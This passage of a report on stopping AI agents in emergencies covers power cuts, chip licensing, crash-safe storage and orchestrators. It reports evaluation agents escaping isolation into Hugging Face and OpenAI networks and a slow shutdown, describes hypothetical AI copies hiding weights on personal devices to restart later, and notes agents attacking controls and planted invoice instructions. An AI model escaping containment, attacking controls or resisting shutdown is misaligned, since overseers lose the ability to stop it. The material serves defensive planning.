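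OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nine days after the break-in began. From July 13 to 19, the agents had worked their way into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face could end the intrusion into its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and it did not know until July 19 that it needed to.

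Even after that, the shutdown took time. OpenAI began ending the evaluation runs shortly after the alert of July 19, and on July 20 it blocked the evaluation from running. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all jobs using that family of models and locked away the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model involved. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found one more version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut that down too.

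Tests by organisations other than OpenAI have also reached the outside world. CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, a short report on the agency's advice, mentions a government-backed assessment in July. Across 10 test runs, researchers counted 19 cases of AI agents acting on real people or organisations. The worst was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source software project. The researchers found no evidence of actual harm.

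The comparison is limited because OpenAI was measuring how well these agents could attack computer systems and had switched off some of their safeguards to do so. An invoice agent with ordinary safeguards is much less likely to look for a way out of its isolation. However, operators usually isolate an agent in an emergency because it has already behaved unexpectedly, so they have less reason than usual to assume that it won't try to get out.

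### Enforcing and checking from outside

The usual reply is that operators should place each control outside the system it restrains and then test whether it works. Control Room meets the first condition fairly well, because the check runs in the inference engine, where a job cannot influence it. The NCSC similarly recommends separating the machines where agents act from the supporting infrastructure and from the services that run the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An agent that took over its own machine would still have to break into another one to restore its access to the model.

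OpenAI's package store failed this condition. It sat outside the agents' sandboxes, but the agents could reach it, and it had its own internet connection. An agent can attack any control it can send requests to. OpenAI's technical report now advises companies to assume that models may attack the controls, and to use several independent ones so that a group of agents would have to defeat all of them at the same time. Independence is hard to judge in practice. For example, two firewalls that staff administer with the same password are not independent, because anyone who has the password can change both.

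Operators should test whether the effect they want to prevent can still happen. After stopping a job, they can send a request under its identifier and see whether the engine refuses it. After revoking the bank key, they can try to use it and ask the bank for a list of recent and pending payments. To test the network block, they can attempt forbidden connections from the agent's own machine while watching the traffic from a device the agent cannot reach. Reports from the agent's own program are unreliable evidence in all these tests, since that program may be the part that has failed.

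Testing during an emergency is too late to fix much, so most of this work has to be done beforehand and kept up. The NCSC advises organisations to check their configurations regularly. OpenAI runs continuous automated checks, some using agents, for unauthorised inference engines that would generate output without consulting Control Room. It also recommends that companies use their own AI agents to continually attack their defences, because small changes by different teams can unintentionally open a gap.

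Such tests find only the routes that the testers, or their agents, think to try. In July, the agents got out through weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so a routine check for known weaknesses on July 7 would probably have found nothing. Monitoring covers some of this gap because it looks for the effects of a breach, such as unexpected traffic, whatever route was used. But Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned after the summer's incidents that detection after the fact "will not be enough" on its own.

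Software checks also have a limit, because whoever controls a machine can replace an inference engine that is set to reject stopped jobs. TechRadar reported this as part of Ho's case for kill switches in hardware.

Operators therefore need to decide in advance how long to spend trying to confirm an isolation. If test traffic still gets out after a few minutes, or if nobody can tell whether it does, they cannot reliably disconnect the machine. CISA's exception then applies, and they should switch it off and accept losing whatever was in its memory.

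## The hard power cut: what it ends and what it leaves running

Someone who can't disconnect a desktop computer from its network can unplug it instead, but a data centre has no single plug. Its designers assume that any cable, breaker or generator will eventually fail, and arrange the power supply so that the servers keep running when one does. Anyone who wants to cut the power has to defeat that protection first.

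### From the grid to the processor

Electricity usually reaches a data centre through a utility's high-voltage lines, and transformers on the site reduce the voltage. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which combines batteries with electronics that keep the output steady. Distribution panels divide the current among rows of racks, and a power strip in each rack feeds the servers. Inside each server, a power supply converts the electricity to the low voltages that processors use.

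When the utility feed fails, the batteries take over at once. They typically last minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start, and the generators can run as long as staff keep refuelling them. Many data centres also duplicate the whole chain, so each server has two power supplies on separate batteries and panels and can run on either one. Training runs can continue from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the program's state), so some operators accept less backup for them than for services that customers are using.

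In a data centre with full backup, the effect of a power cut depends on where someone makes it:

| Where someone cuts the power | What happens to the servers |
|---|---|
| The utility feed | They keep running, on batteries and then on generators |
| The utility feed, with the generators disabled | They stop when the batteries run out, typically within minutes |
| One of two duplicate supply paths | They keep running on the other path |
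| Both power cords of one server | That server stops within a fraction of a second; the others keep running |
| The emergency power-off for one room | Every server in the room stops almost at once; other rooms keep running |

Unplugging a server is a more reliable way to keep it off than pressing its power button. Most servers contain a small separate computer for remote management, which runs on standby power while the main processors are off. Anyone who controls that computer can switch the server back on over the network.

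### The emergency power-off button

Computer rooms have emergency power-off buttons to protect people from fire and electrocution. Firefighters who spray water on live equipment can receive a fatal shock, and a faulty circuit can keep a fire burning. The button, usually near an exit, disconnects the backup batteries' output as well as the utility supply, because the batteries would otherwise keep the racks live. It also stops the room's air conditioning, which could spread smoke. The American electrical code lets computer rooms follow less restrictive wiring rules if they have this kind of disconnect.

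A visitor who mistakes the emergency power-off button for a door release can shut down the whole room. Operators therefore cover the buttons, and some follow the ordinary wiring rules instead so that they don't need one. Many of the buttons work by sending current to a coil that opens the breakers. This is the reverse of de-energise to trip, in which losing current causes the shutdown. A broken wire therefore won't shut the room down by accident, but it can stop the button from working in an emergency.

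An AI developer that plans to rely on such a button should therefore check that it exists, that it works and which equipment it covers. One button rarely covers a whole site, and a large AI site has many rooms. Cutting power to all of them at once could also disturb the regional grid, which would suddenly lose hundreds of megawatts of demand. The servers can tolerate the loss of cooling because, unlike a reactor, they produce almost no heat once the power is off.

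### The argument for cutting the power

Suppose staff at an AI developer discover that an agent in one of their data centres is breaking into other companies' networks, and they can't tell whether their network blocks are working. The argument for cutting the power has four premises:

1. The dangerous activity runs only on equipment that the staff can reach.
2. A processor without power computes nothing.
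3. Cutting the power needs no cooperation from the software.
4. Nothing elsewhere carries the activity on.

If all four are true, the power cut ends the activity. But they are not equally secure.

A processor physically cannot compute without power, however capable the model becomes. However, a power cut, like any other way of stopping a system, leaves its external effects in place. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines an agent in a data centre that writes and distributes malware exploiting numerous unknown security flaws. The developer terminates the agent, but significant damage may still follow.

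The main advantage of a power cut over other kinds of stop is that someone who opens a breaker by hand does not have to rely on the program to exit or on a firewall to work. In practice, though, staff often cut power remotely, through network-connected power strips or the management computers inside the servers. An agent that has taken over those controls could lock the staff out or restore the power. Gruetzemacher proposes that all large-scale power generation and distribution keep a physical shutdown that people control and that no cyberattack alone can bypass. Restarting would require two people to authenticate themselves physically. A data centre could adopt the same rule for its own breakers.

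A power cut needs people to cooperate, perhaps including electricians, security guards and the building's owner. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who the "we" in the question is. Once other services depend on a system, some people have a reason to oppose switching it off, because they would lose income or something they need. In a shared data centre, this includes customers who have nothing to do with the agent. A single server can run virtual machines for several companies, and cutting its power stops all of them, whereas revoking the agent's credentials would leave the other companies' machines running.

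### Copies and mistaken identity

Whether staff can reach all the equipment depends on what the system is doing. A large training run usually needs its processors to work in step, so cutting power to some of them will often halt the whole run. The provider of a model that serves customers, however, may keep replicas in several regions so that the service survives the loss of a building. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many machines, and no single plug cuts power to them all.

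According to *Can't we just unplug it?*, software engineers consider it a devastating criticism of a design that one failure could bring it down, and they explicitly plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of their machines. To shut down such a system, staff have to find every copy and cut its power, even if nobody intended the redundancy to resist a shutdown. The essay lists redundancy among six properties, any one of which can be enough to make a system hard to unplug. The others are rapid gains in power, harm that people fail to notice, dependence, the ability to defend itself, and the ability to replicate and grow.

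Staff also have to identify the right machines. The network address on attack traffic may not lead to them, because many programs can share one address and an agent can relay its traffic through a computer it has broken into. An orchestrator may have moved the program since staff last checked. If they cut power to the wrong room, unrelated services fail while the agent keeps running, and staff may stop looking for it because they believe they have stopped it.

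Governments would have the same problem on a larger scale. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. Participants did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, about a week later in the game. The organisers chose that interval, so it is weak evidence of how long a real investigation would take. But OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, even though it owned the machines they ran on.

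Even if staff find every running copy, something else may continue the activity later. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its weights among many people's personal devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program restarts the system. He acknowledges that running a model this way might take too much computation and be very slow. At present, the activity seems much more likely to continue through something ordinary, such as a scheduled job at another company or a second agent that already has the first one's instructions.

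The case for cutting the power is therefore strongest when a system's weights and programs are all in known data centres and it has no access to machines elsewhere. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly straightforward technically to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. The largest models are harder to spread this way because few computers outside data centres can run them at a useful speed. This limit is weaker for smaller models and doesn't apply to ordinary malware that a large model has written.

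### Cutting power beyond one building

If a system has spread beyond the buildings its developer controls, only governments could attempt a wider shutdown. Barnett and colleagues propose first tracing which hardware the system runs on, for example from its network addresses, but warn that this could be effectively impossible. To slow its spread, cloud providers and online banks could check that each customer is a real person. As last resorts for a system on personal computers, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyber weapons widely.

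Authorities who want to stop a known data centre would do better to send someone to switch off its breakers than to shut down the grid. In a grid shutdown, homes and shops would lose power immediately, while the data centre ran on its generators, perhaps for days. Hospitals have generators too, but few of the pharmacies and clinics around them do. A grid shutdown would work better against a system running on personal computers, since most of those have no backup beyond a laptop battery.

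Gruetzemacher ranks such measures in three classes by the damage they do. Class 0 covers anything up to disrupting a single data centre, so it includes the emergency power-off button. Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, for example by shutting down whole regions of a cloud provider or parts of the network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including power and production. He expects a large jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because an incident that cannot be contained by disrupting one data centre probably involves many copies or many agents.

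The stated risk in Class 1 is that losing digital infrastructure for days could break supply chains. Class 2 would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control over civilisation, and would require authorisation at the highest political level. He says the damage from the incident should roughly match the damage from the measure before anyone uses it.

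The rule is sensible, but leaders would have to estimate two very uncertain quantities in a hurry. Gruetzemacher wants extremely confident verification before Class 2, but concedes that this may take time. Class 1 also assumes that the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, the same weak premise as in the argument for a single data centre. If the authorities restore power before removing the threat, they may face it again. His most practical proposal is to prepare food, medical and power supplies in advance, so that a shutdown would do less harm and leaders would be less afraid to order one.

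*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. Vermeer leaves out cutting power to data centres because it is too local. He does examine detonating nuclear warheads in space, which would create electromagnetic pulses that induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. A strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations.

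Buildings would weaken the pulses. Metal siding without windows reduces the field strength about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulses might therefore do more damage to the electricity grid than to the computers they were meant for. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable. He suggests that authorities might instead cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region if they can identify specific targets.

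He also examines shutting down the internet, which would slow a system's spread but not remove existing copies. One method is to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate these servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Whatever the method, people would then have to coordinate the removal of the remaining copies without the internet.

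Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread around the world, which strengthens the case for cutting power early. Switching off one data centre by mistake is expensive, but far less so than any of the measures available once copies of the system have left it.

### Off-switches built into processors

A power cut requires someone to find the machine. Chip makers could avoid this by building processors that stop unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes doing this with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread throughout each AI chip. The design relies on renewed permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location with no internet connection. The invoice agent's expiring bank key works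 the same way, but it cuts off access to a bank account instead of stopping a whole chip.

Each security block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a national regulator. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature using a public key fixed in its circuitry, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation the block allows reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a simple task the chip needs, such as routing data. Every request contains a new random number, so an old licence cannot be reused.

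The large number of blocks is meant to defeat tampering. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them, and repeat the work on every chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. His main aim is to stop a secret, well-funded group from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. The design has not been tested in a chip, and the estimates are his own.

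Chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing those already in use takes even longer. Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would put the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Existing chips could support this within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. A firmware check would be easier to defeat, though, because a skilled attacker with physical access might need to break only one mechanism.

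Manufacturers also have little reason to add such a switch to every chip voluntarily. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "pause button" for governments and says that regulation or a treaty would probably be needed to make manufacturers include it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed licensed chips in 2024, holds a similar view, according to Axios. It says countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all the chips carried the mechanism. Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of such hardware mechanisms as low, but saw no technological obstacle to controls at the level of the data centre.

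The licensing system would itself need protection. Anyone who stole the authoriser's secret key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. A flaw in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work. Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in different places and requiring several independent parties to approve their use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a milder response, in which a chip without a valid licence runs at reduced capacity. This might get a hospital through a licensing failure, but it would also let a dangerous model keep running at a slower speed.

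Licensing would complement a power cut well, because the usage allowance in Petrie's design resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. If an orchestrator or a careless employee switched the servers back on, the AI chips would do nothing until the authoriser issued new licences. The agent's own program could still restart, since it probably runs on ordinary processors, but it would get no output from a model on the licensed chips.

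On its own, licensing would be slow in an emergency. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken connection to the authoriser does not stop legitimate users. An authoriser who refused to renew a licence might therefore wait days for the chip to stop. Ten-minute licences would stop it sooner, but then any ten-minute fault in the licensing service would shut down every chip that depended on it. With licences that last for days, staff would still have to use the breakers to stop a model within minutes.

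## How an abrupt stop corrupts data, and how software survives it

Opening a breaker stops every program on the circuit partway through whatever it was saving. Most of the data on the drives survives because nothing was changing it then. The data at risk is mostly from the last few seconds or minutes of writes, including some that the programs had already counted as finished. Software has crash consistency if its stored data remains valid no matter when it is stopped. This is hard to achieve. *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2014) notes that ten years passed between the release of commercial databases and a working method of recovering them after a crash, and another five before anyone proved the method correct.

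### From the program to the drive

When the invoice agent's program adds a line to its payment log, the line passes through up to three temporary stores, all of which lose their data when the power is cut. The program first collects the line in a buffer in its own memory. It then passes the line to the operating system, which keeps it in a part of memory called the page cache and immediately reports success, but may wait many seconds before sending it to the drive. Solid-state drives (SSDs) store data in flash chips, which keep it without power, but most also have a small, fast memory where the line may wait first.

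A program that crashes loses only its own buffer, because the operating system still saves the data it has already received. A power cut empties all three stores. Ending a program abruptly therefore puts its files at less risk than cutting the machine's power, even though the program gets no warning in either case.

Programmers can shorten the wait with the fsync command. It makes the operating system send a file's data to the drive and tell the drive to empty its cache into the flash. It returns only when the drive reports that this is done. The command is slow, so programmers use it sparingly. For example, NATS, a system that passes messages between programs, by default calls fsync every two minutes instead of before it acknowledges each message. Jepsen's *NATS 2.12.1* (2025), a report from a company that tests distributed systems, found that a single power failure could make NATS lose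 acknowledged messages, although it keeps copies on several machines. For this to happen, something else had to go wrong around the same time, such as another machine pausing or losing its connection.

Synadia, the company behind NATS, replied that operators can change the interval, and that people generally treat it as the most data a total power loss can destroy. Cutting power to a whole room makes every copy in it lose its page cache at the same moment. If all the copies were in that room, up to two minutes of acknowledged messages could disappear.

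### Lost, torn and reordered writes

A power cut can damage recent writes in three ways. A lost write never reaches the flash. A torn write reaches it only in part, so the record begins with new data and ends with old data. Writes can also be saved out of order, because operating systems and drives rearrange them to save time, so a later write can survive when an earlier one does not. Reordering causes many of the problems because programs often rely on the order in which they saved things.

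Suppose the invoice agent's program keeps a payments file and an index. After paying an invoice, it adds a line with the amount and date to the payments file. It then adds the invoice number to the index, together with the position of that line. Before paying anything, it checks the index. If someone cuts the power just after both writes, either file may have reached the flash without the other:

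| What survives the cut | What happens after a restart |
|---|---|
| Both entries | The program correctly treats the invoice as paid |
| The payment, but not the index entry | The program finds nothing in the index and pays again, although a record of the first payment is on the drive |
| The index entry, but not the payment | The program treats the invoice as paid, but the accountants cannot find the amount or the date |
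| Neither entry | The program pays again, and nothing on the drive shows that it has done so |

Pillai and colleagues, who use a similar example with two files, add that the file system may record that a file has grown before it saves the new contents. The payments file then has a line of the right length in the right place, but filled with garbage.

If the programmer calls fsync on the payments file before changing the index, an index entry can't survive without its payment record. A payment record can still survive without its index entry, but the program can repair this by rebuilding the index from the payments file at every start. Careful file handling can't completely fix the problem in the last row, because the bank may accept a payment before the program has written anything.

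### Cutting the power to real drives

Calling fsync protects data only if the drive has saved what it reports as saved. Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2013) tested this on 15 SSDs from five manufacturers in *Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault*. They built a circuit that cut a drive's power on a signal from a separate port, so that neither the operating system nor the drive could shut down cleanly. Before each cut, several processes wrote 4-kilobyte records to random places on the drive, waiting for confirmation after each one. Every record contained a checksum (a short number computed from the data, which reveals damage), a timestamp and its intended location. After restoring the power, the researchers could use these to tell whether a record was damaged, misplaced, missing or out of order.

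Researchers cut the power more than 3,000 times, and 13 of the 15 drives failed. Eight drives lost or reordered writes that they had confirmed. Three returned records with random errors, and three tore writes, which happened 72 times in 441 cuts. Two of those last three were the most expensive drives in the test. The worst failures destroyed far more than recent writes. One drive lost access to 30.5 percent of its data after eight cuts, and another stopped responding after 136.

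In a follow-up, *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault*, Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2016) traced many of the lost and reordered writes to a bug in how Linux sent drives the command to empty their caches. They retested six drives on a corrected version. The share of power cuts that caused these errors fell from 100 percent to 4 percent on one drive, and three others had no such errors. On the remaining two, about a third of cuts still caused them. The original count of 13 therefore overstates how many drives were at fault, though several had other failures that the bug doesn't explain.

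The follow-up also added two drives, bringing the total to 14 failures among 17 drives. The three that passed all had power-loss protection, typically a capacitor that stores enough energy for the drive to finish saving its cache. But two other protected drives failed, one with both random errors and torn writes. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a capacitor may not be enough unless manufacturers design the drive's hardware and internal software together. They also measured one drive's current and found bursts of activity after it had finished a write, probably because it was reorganising its data. An operator who waits for a drive to finish writing before cutting the power therefore can't be sure that it is idle.

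These drives date from 2009 to 2012, and the researchers chose the most demanding pattern of writes they could. A lightly used modern drive would probably do better, but the evidence on newer drives is thin. In February 2022, enthusiast Russ Bishop pulled the cable on four SSDs from four manufacturers after each had confirmed emptying its cache. According to Neowin's *Beware*, two lost the data anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Some Consumer NVMe SSDs Reportedly More Prone To Data Loss* notes that most consumer drives lack the capacitors found in enterprise drives. HotHardware's *Heads-Up* attributes this to cost.

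Four drives are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test suggests that the problem persisted after the Linux bug was fixed. A data centre is more likely than a home to use protected drives, but an AI developer that expects to cut its own power should still follow the advice Zheng and colleagues gave in 2013 and test the exact drive models it uses under real power failures.

### Crash-testing the programs

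Even on a perfect drive, a program can lose data if its developers make wrong assumptions about the file system, the part of the operating system that organises files. Pillai and colleagues tested six Linux file systems and found that they differ in which changes they save together and in what order. For instance, if a program adds data to one file and then renames another, ext3 in one common mode saves the addition before the renaming. Its successor, ext4, does not always do so in the same mode.

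They then built a tool called ALICE to find programs that depend on such details. ALICE records every file operation a program makes during a typical task, such as adding an entry to a database. From this record, it constructs many of the states in which a crash could leave the files, including states with reordered or half-finished operations. It then tests whether the program can recover its data from each state. Because this doesn't require cutting the power, ALICE can try thousands of states.

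ALICE found 60 vulnerabilities in 11 widely used programs, including several databases and the version-control system Git. Twelve of them could lose data, and 25 could leave a program unable to open its data. Another five caused silent errors, in which the program carries on with wrong data. Silent errors may be the most dangerous for an agent, because a payment program that can't open its records stops making payments, while one with wrong records can keep making them.

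The figure of 60 assumes a file system that gives programs unusually little protection in a crash. ALICE found between 10 and 31 of the vulnerabilities on each of the file systems then in use. The developers of some of the programs had also never promised that their software would survive a crash. The results still matter to an operator, because moving a program to a different file system can expose a vulnerability even if the program's code stays the same.

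### Journals, logs and atomic replacement

Many file systems protect their own structure with a journal. Before changing their list of which parts of the drive belong to which file, for example, they write a description of the change to a reserved area. When the power returns, they make the changes that were fully described and ignore the rest. In the usual configuration, the journal covers the structure of the file system but not the contents of the files. Some file systems can journal the contents too. These modes are often slow, but in tests by Pillai and colleagues they saved every operation in order. Even then, the file system has no record that a payment and its index entry belong together.

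The program can supply that record with write-ahead logging, which most databases use in some form. For the invoice agent, it works as follows:

1. The program writes both intended changes to a separate log, with a checksum, and calls fsync.
2. It changes the payments file and the index, and calls fsync on both.
3. It deletes the log entry.

If the power fails during the first step, the checksum doesn't match, so the program discards the entry when it restarts and neither file changes. If the power fails during the second step, the log entry is complete, so the program makes both changes again. Repeating them does no harm as long as the entry gives the exact position of each change, because the program then writes the same data to the same place.

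Write-ahead logging depends on the log reaching the flash before the changes it describes. Zheng and colleagues point out that a drive that reverses this order, or loses only the log record, will probably leave the database with incorrect data. A company whose software is correct can therefore still lose records if its drives have either fault.

A simpler method, atomic replacement, suits a small file that a program always rewrites in full, such as an agent's list of unfinished tasks. The program writes the new list to a temporary file, calls fsync, and then renames the temporary file to the old file's name. On a file system with a journal, the renaming either happens completely or doesn't happen, so the program finds the whole old list or the whole new one after a power cut. *Lecture*, a University of Washington course page on crash consistency, compares this sequence with emptying the original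 file and then writing the new contents, which leaves an empty or partial list if the power is cut between those steps.

Developers still get this sequence wrong. Pillai and colleagues found that the database HSQLDB deleted the old file before renaming the new one, so a crash between the two steps could leave no file under the original name, which renaming is meant to prevent. Other programs called fsync on a new file but not on the folder that listed it, so the file could vanish in a crash. Companies that build agents can avoid most of these mistakes by keeping important records in an established database instead of writing their own files.

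### Software that stops only by crashing

Software that has to survive a power cut anyway may not need a separate procedure for shutting down cleanly. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes building internet services that can stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Its main argument is that developers find bugs in recovery code sooner if that code runs at every start. Ordinarily, recovery code runs only after rare failures that are hard to simulate, so its bugs can go unnoticed for years.

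Shutting down cleanly and restarting can also take longer than crashing and recovering. In what Candea and Fox call a casual comparison, a Red Hat Linux system took 104 seconds to shut down cleanly and start again, but 75 seconds to come back after a crash. For Windows XP, the times were 61 and 48 seconds. Neither crash lost important data, although a few trials on idle machines would be weak evidence about a busy database.

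Each component of a crash-only system has an external off switch that uses none of the component's own code. The switch might be a command that makes the operating system end the program at once, or the machine's power button. Components keep all important data in dedicated stores such as databases, which must also survive crashes. Each component sets a time limit on every request it sends, so that it doesn't wait forever for a component that has crashed. Resources come on leases that expire, like the ten-minute bank key described earlier. Every request includes all the information a fresh replica would need to take over the work.

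This design would make an emergency stop much easier to order. Staff who know that a system survives crashes don't have to weigh damaged records against continuing harm, and can stop it on suspicion. Candea and Fox argue similarly about ordinary faults: when recovery causes little disruption, it can be better to crash a component that might be healthy than to let a faulty one keep running. However, they expect software to restart the component automatically, which staff do not want after an emergency stop.

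The approach makes software somewhat slower, because programs often run faster by keeping recent changes in memory. Candea and Fox also limited their proposal to services within one data centre that handle large numbers of short tasks, and they knew of no existing system with all the properties they wanted. An agent's task may take hours and involve a bank, an email provider and several suppliers, none of which has to follow the agent developer's rules. Crash-only design therefore protects the company's own records better than the task as a whole.

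### Stored weights and training runs

A power cut rarely harms the stored copy of a model that is serving customers, because the inference engine only reads it. The cut erases the copy in memory and any unfinished responses, but the engine can reload the weights from storage. A cut while staff are installing a new version could leave a partial file, which atomic replacement prevents. The drive itself could also fail, like the one that lost nearly a third of its data, so operators need a second copy elsewhere and a checksum to check whether the first is intact.

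Training is different because it changes the weights continually. The program keeps the current weights in the processors' memory and saves a checkpoint only from time to time. A power cut destroys all the work since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time away from training.

In 1974, John Young published a formula for the best compromise. Call the time needed to write a checkpoint *C*, the mean time between failures *M*, and the interval between checkpoints *T*. If training pauses during each save, saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and wastes *T*/2 of work, and this happens once in every *M*, so failures waste a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total waste is

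*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

and it is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives *T* = √(2*CM*). This is an approximation that works when *C* is much smaller than *M*. It ignores the time needed to restart, which is the same for every interval.

If a checkpoint takes 1 minute to write and failures come every 180 minutes on average, the best interval between checkpoints is √360, or about 19 minutes. A cut at a random moment loses about 9.5 minutes of work on average. Saving checkpoints and losing work to failures each waste about 5 percent of the time, or 10.5 percent together. Saving every 5 minutes would waste about 21 percent, and saving once an hour about 18 percent.

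A failure every three hours is realistic for a large run. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 processors, or one about every 3.1 hours. Engineers have since become better at recovering from them. ByteDance reported in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) that a three-month run on 9,600 processors spent 97 percent of its time on productive training. Faster checkpoints are one way to reduce the time lost. If writing a checkpoint took 6 seconds instead of a minute, Young's formula would give an interval of 6 minutes between checkpoints, and the run would waste about 3.3 percent of its time in total.

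Some developers make checkpoints this fast by copying them into the memory of other machines and writing them to drives less often. If one machine fails, the copy survives on the others. An emergency power-off for the whole room erases those copies too, and the run has to return to the last checkpoint on a drive, which may be much older. A developer that wants to be able to cut the power should therefore consider this loss when deciding how often to write checkpoints to drives.

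Lost training is a weak reason to delay an emergency stop. On 16,384 processors, 9.5 minutes of work is about 2,600 processor-hours, or about $8,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Staff could lose less work by waiting for the next checkpoint, but this could let a dangerous run continue for another 19 minutes. A cut during a save should lose at most one more interval of work, provided the program keeps the old checkpoint until the new one is complete. Whether staff can trust a checkpoint from a run that misbehaved is a separate question.

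### Half-finished tasks and paying twice

An agent's unfinished work is harder to recover than a training run because part of it is on other organisations' computers. In the invoice example, neither order of steps is safe on its own. If the program records the payment before sending the request to the bank, a cut between the two steps leaves a record of a payment that never happened, and the supplier goes unpaid. If it sends the request first, it risks the double payment described earlier.

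The usual remedy is to make the operation idempotent, which means doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but transferring $2,000 is not. The bank can make a transfer idempotent by accepting a unique key with each request and storing the keys it has already handled. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the original confirmation and moves no money.

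To use this, the program first writes the intended payment and its key to its log and calls fsync. It then sends the request and records the bank's confirmation. After a restart, it resends every request that has no recorded confirmation, using the same key. The bank makes the payment if it never received the original request, and otherwise only returns the missing confirmation.

An AI agent can defeat this protection more easily than ordinary software can. A model may respond differently to the same invoice the second time, for example by splitting one payment into two. If the model also generates the keys, the bank treats these as new requests and pays them. The conventional program around the model should therefore derive the key from something fixed, such as the supplier's name and the invoice number. It should also finish any payment already in its log before it prompts the model for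 new instructions.

If the agent stays off for longer than the bank stores its keys, a repeated request would look new and the bank would pay twice. This could happen if the bank deletes keys after a day and an investigation keeps the agent off for a week. After a stop that long, staff should compare the log with the bank's own list of payments before anything resends a request.

When an operation can't be made idempotent, Candea and Fox give three options: roll it back, apply a compensating operation, or tolerate the inconsistency that repeating it causes. Rolling back works mainly inside the company's own databases. A compensating operation is a new step that offsets an earlier one, such as asking a supplier to return a duplicate payment. It seldom restores the original situation exactly, since the supplier may refuse, or take weeks to repay and leave the company short of money in the meantime.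 Tolerating the inconsistency is probably best for a duplicate reminder email.

Companies can buy software that keeps track of multi-step tasks, but it can have faults too. Jepsen tested one such platform, Orkes Conductor, and found that it sometimes abandoned tasks it had accepted, marked tasks as complete without running them, or ran the same task more than once at the same time. Orkes has fixed the serious errors, but developers should still make each step idempotent and check important results directly with the bank or supplier.

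The order of steps in a task also affects how much an abrupt stop leaves half-finished. If the agent does all its reading and checking first and makes its payments at the end, a cut at a random moment will usually come before it has changed anything outside the company.

All these methods are suitable only if the company still wants the task done. If staff cut the power because they suspected fraud, completing the unconfirmed payments could complete the fraud. The program should then start in a mode that only lists those payments, so that a person can decide whether to complete, cancel or reverse each one. The setting for that mode must be stored persistently, and every replica must read it at startup. Otherwise, an orchestrator could start a new copy in normal mode, and that copy could send the payments before anyone had seen the list.

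## The race between shutdown and recovery

Companies use orchestrators to restart crashed programs automatically, so that services such as supplier payments keep running without staff having to step in. But an orchestrator may not distinguish a program that staff have killed in an emergency from one that has crashed, so it can restart the program and undo the shutdown.

### Why stopped software comes back

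Several things could restart the invoice agent. The orchestrator is set to keep a certain number of copies of the program running, and it starts a new one whenever there are too few. Each machine may also have a watchdog, a timer that a healthy program keeps resetting. If the program freezes or exits, the timer runs out and the watchdog restarts the program or the whole machine.

The invoice queue has its own form of recovery. A copy that takes an invoice has to confirm when it has finished. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the queue gives the invoice to another copy. If staff killed the first copy because hidden instructions in the invoice made it misbehave, the next copy receives the same instructions and may misbehave too.

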